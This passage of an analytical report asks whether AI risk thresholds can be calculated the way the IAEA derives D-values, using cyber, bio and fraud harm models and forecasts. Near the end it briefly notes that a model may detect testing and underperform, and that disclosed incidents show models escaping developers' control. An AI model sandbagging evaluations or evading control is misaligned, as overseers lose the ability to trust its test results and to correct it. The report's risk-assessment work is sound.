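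The team invited 43 experts to estimate how AI would change these factors, and nine agreed. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates for a single kind of attack, so the nine covered only one kind, ransomware against a small company. For the other eight kinds of attack, the team used a language model to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

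With the best AI of late 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine models. It fell in the other two, both of which involve fairly skilled attackers. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead or slow down such people. But the two falls may be a product of the method, because the simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than the ones they started from, which lowers the average when the original range includes a few very large losses.

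The ransomware model is the only one with estimates from both human and simulated experts. The two agreed fairly well on the chance of success at each step, but the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. Such differences multiply, so if three factors are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of about 37. In the finished model, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the simulated ones. The team advised against using its exact figures for decisions.

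*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar approach based on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that researchers can update as evidence comes in. The paper applies the approach to phishing as an illustration but does not propose a particular threshold.

### Forecasts of biological risk

Researchers have far less data on biological attacks, so they depend even more on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

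*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models epidemics that individuals or very small groups start deliberately. It estimates what would happen if AI gave effective help with both laboratory work and planning, and nobody added further safeguards. Eleven reviewers made their own estimates. Brackets in the table show 90% ranges.

| | Without this help | With it |
|---|---|---|
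| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

Righetti values the additional 12,000 expected deaths at about $100 billion a year, and concludes that AI with these abilities would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. This is close to a D-value calculation because it uses a published model to connect a defined ability to a defined harm. But Righetti assumed an ability and calculated the resulting risk. The IAEA worked in the opposite direction, from an assumed injury to the activity that would cause it. Righetti's highest estimate of expected deaths with AI is also about 250 times his lowest.

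A randomised trial has since tested part of the link between AI and laboratory skill. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a set of molecular biology tasks. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from the summer of 2025. In the internet group, 6.6% completed all three of the most important tasks, compared with 5.2% in the AI group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

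The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. People with a strong forecasting record predicted 8% and 16%.

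These results are a reason not to set a threshold by expert estimate alone. They are weaker evidence that AI doesn't help, because only about four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. With numbers that small, the trial could not rule out that AI had doubled the success rate. The models tested are also well over a year old.

Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in laboratory success only slightly more than doubled the forecast risk. That seems reasonable, since an attacker would need more than laboratory skill, but it means evaluators can't assume that harm rises in proportion to what they measure.

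### A proposed minimum for cyberattacks

The nearest thing to a D-value for AI is in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026). They wanted a minimum threshold that all developers would share, and for cyberattacks and biological weapons they started from expected harm.

For cyberattacks, the team began with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then estimated that it would cost about $68 billion a year more if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They assumed many of the inputs themselves, including how the $500 billion divides among types of attack.

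The team compared this $68 billion with the $1 billion of damage in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. The comparison is loose because California's figure applies to a single incident, while the $68 billion is a yearly total, mostly from small crimes.

The proposed threshold is much simpler than the harm model. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once an AI model could sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within 100 million tokens. No AI model had done this before 2026. In tests that spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having High cyber capability and added safeguards. Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold.

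Anterola and colleagues say this threshold would stand even if their dollar figures changed, because it is based on the jump from no successes to some. So they built a model of harm but did not calculate the threshold from it. The first success makes a good minimum threshold because it is clear and can be checked. But it would not help a regulator decide how much stricter to be with later models that succeed nearly every time.

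They could not set a biological threshold because no single existing test covers the whole route to harm, has been validated by several developers and still leaves room for models to improve. For AI that automates AI research, they proposed a threshold based on speed and did not try to model harm. A model would cross it by making AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

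### The D-value steps applied to fraud

To calculate a D-value, the IAEA chose an injury, set a dose criterion, fixed the exposure and solved for the activity. The same steps can produce an AI threshold for fraud. The figures in this example are invented.

The harm is the money that companies lose to one kind of fraud, and the criterion is that a new AI model may add no more than $50 million a year. In the scenario, criminals have unrestricted use of the model and make 1,000 attempts a year. Each success costs a company $5 million. Then

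allowed rise in success rate = $50 million / (1,000 × $5 million) = 0.01

The model may raise the success rate by one percentage point, for example from 10% to 11%. That would mean ten more successful frauds a year.

Evaluators cannot observe criminals' success rate with a model before its release, so they need to convert that rate into a test score. Suppose that a model scoring 40 out of 100 gives criminals no help, and that each point above 40 raises their success rate by 0.05 percentage points. A rise of one percentage point then requires a score 20 points higher, so the threshold is 60.

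The table shows what happens if the true link between score and success is ten times stronger or weaker.

| Rise in success rate per test point | Score at which extra losses reach $50 million | Extra yearly losses at a score of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 42 | $500 million |
| 0.05 percentage points | 60 | $50 million |
| 0.005 percentage points | none | $5 million |

If the link is ten times stronger than estimated, a threshold of 60 allows ten times the intended losses. If it is ten times weaker, even a perfect score adds only $15 million, and the regulator has restricted models needlessly. An error of this size is plausible, given how far apart the human and simulated experts were on ransomware.

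The scenario also holds the number of attempts fixed, although AI could easily change that number. If 10% of attempts succeed, 100 more attempts would cause another $50 million in losses, even if AI made none of the attempts more convincing. No single factor accounted for most of the change in all nine of Murray and colleagues' models, so a threshold based on the success rate alone could miss a large part of the harm.

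A regulator would also have to decide what baseline to measure the additional $50 million against, which is difficult. If it compared each model with the previous one, five successive models could each add $40 million a year, or $200 million in total, without any of them crossing the threshold. Developers do not agree on a baseline, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A fixed baseline date would prevent this problem. OpenAI uses one for biology, where it compares the help a model gives with what was available from tools in 2021.

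### Assuming that control is lost

Like the D-value, an AI threshold could start from a loss of control. Evaluators would assume that safeguards have failed and that a person with a given level of skill is already attempting an attack. They would then look for the level of AI ability at which, say, 5% of such attempts succeed. They would not need to know how many criminals there are or how often safeguards fail.

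The fraud example goes beyond this because it counts the attempts made in a year. Murray and colleagues' cyber models also include the number of attackers, but they assume that every attacker has full access to the AI model, so they describe what could happen without working safeguards.

A full risk threshold needs all the probabilities. Righetti had to estimate how many people would try to start an epidemic in a given year, which nobody can observe directly. Anterola and colleagues had to estimate how much each way of releasing a model limits access by criminals. They calculated that keeping the extra losses below $1 billion would require cutting criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were open to the public. They did not show that any existing system of customer checks and monitoring achieves this.

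Hazard thresholds and risk thresholds suit different decisions. If a model crosses a hazard threshold, its developer knows that the model needs safeguards. To decide whether those safeguards are good enough, the developer has to estimate risk. Koessler and colleagues warned that ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too strict, because something else prevents many possible harms. This is a good argument against banning a model for crossing a hazard threshold, but a weaker one against requiring further checks.

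### How far the comparison holds

A model's test result depends on how the evaluator runs the test far more than a radioactive source's measured activity depends on who measures it. In the simulated network attack, letting models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten, which is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 56%.

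Evaluators can deal with much of this by using a fixed budget and fixed software around the model, and by running more attempts. The IAEA also had to fix its exposure conditions, but people who find a source do not usually try to increase their dose. A criminal may well spend more than the test budget if the attack is profitable, so that budget should reflect what a serious attacker could afford.

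The link between dose and injury is harder to carry over to AI. Bone marrow responds to a given dose in much the same way in every country and decade, but the link between a model's test score and harm is less well understood and can change. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, scored about 35% on a virology troubleshooting test, and human experts scored about 22%. Yet novices who used models from that summer in Active Site's trial did no better than those with only the internet.

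The D-values also began as expert judgement and could be wrong by a factor of ten, so supporters of calculated AI thresholds can fairly defend starting with rough numbers. However, the IAEA's experts could draw on animal experiments and on people whose doses were roughly known. AI researchers would need many more trials like Active Site's to have comparable evidence.

The IAEA's categories are also wide enough to tolerate such errors, since a tenfold error usually moves a source by no more than one category. Some conclusions about AI would also survive large errors. If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion, Anterola and colleagues' estimate for a publicly available model falls from $68 billion to about $14 billion, still far above the $1 billion line. Their result for access limited to vetted customers is much less secure, because the upper end of its range is already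 close to that line. A regulator could use this kind of calculation to sort cases into broad bands, but not to separate two AI models with similar scores.

A lost capsule injures only the people who handle it or stay near it, whereas thousands of people can use the same AI model at once. An AI threshold could be based on a single attack, just as the D-value is based on injury to one person, but it would miss much of the harm from ordinary crime. About 73% of the $68 billion comes from low-skilled attacks such as phishing, where each loss is fairly small and the total depends mostly on the number of attempts. A threshold based on a single attack makes more sense where one success could be catastrophic.

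The last difference is that an AI model, unlike caesium, can become more dangerous after its release if someone retrains it or connects it to better software. It may also detect that it is being tested and perform worse than it could. Criminals change their methods, and defenders respond. SaferAI did not model those responses in detail. Anterola and colleagues left defensive uses of AI out of their main estimate, but calculated that cutting the losses from low-skilled attacks by three quarters would reduce the total from $68 billion to $31 billion.

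A regulator could give each AI threshold an expiry date and require new tests when a model gains important tools. Publishing the calculation would make updates easier, because anyone could replace an outdated figure and see how the threshold changes. But regulators would have to keep repeating the work, which the IAEA has not had to do.

### Which harms come closest

Fraud and other common cybercrime come closest to meeting the conditions for a calculated threshold. Attacks are frequent, the harm is mostly financial, and researchers can compare how people perform with and without AI. But the data are still poor, because victims often don't report attacks and attackers rarely disclose failed ones. In 2024, the FBI received about 860,000 complaints of internet crime, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, a small fraction of the estimated $500 billion lost worldwide.

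Attacks on company networks are the next closest. Evaluators can repeat them safely in a simulation, but success in a simulation only roughly predicts success against a real company. Biology is much further away, because there are too few real attacks to check an estimate of the overall risk, though trials can measure some of the skills involved, which might support a hazard threshold. Automated AI research and loss of control are the furthest, because nobody has a tested model of how they would lead to harm.

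The harms that are easiest to calculate are not the ones that most worry AI developers, which is awkward for regulators. A threshold based on phishing losses would do little to help regulators decide when a model is too dangerous in biology.

An accident record is beginning to form for AI, mostly for cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations within a month in 2025. Later that year, Anthropic reported that AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. These cases show that AI can do much of the work in a real attack, but they don't show how many similar attempts failed or how well the attackers would have done without AI.

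The incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 add to this record. Anthropic has linked some of them to faulty training environments, so they may be more useful for studying how models escape their developers' control than for estimating how much AI helps criminals. Like the IAEA's table of accidents, the disclosures leave out cases in which nothing went wrong.

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act both require developers to report serious incidents, and Anterola and colleagues expect those reports to improve their estimates. The reports would be most useful for setting thresholds if they included the model's test scores, the tools and access the attacker had, and the resulting losses. Researchers would also need data on failed attempts, which reports of serious incidents are unlikely to include.
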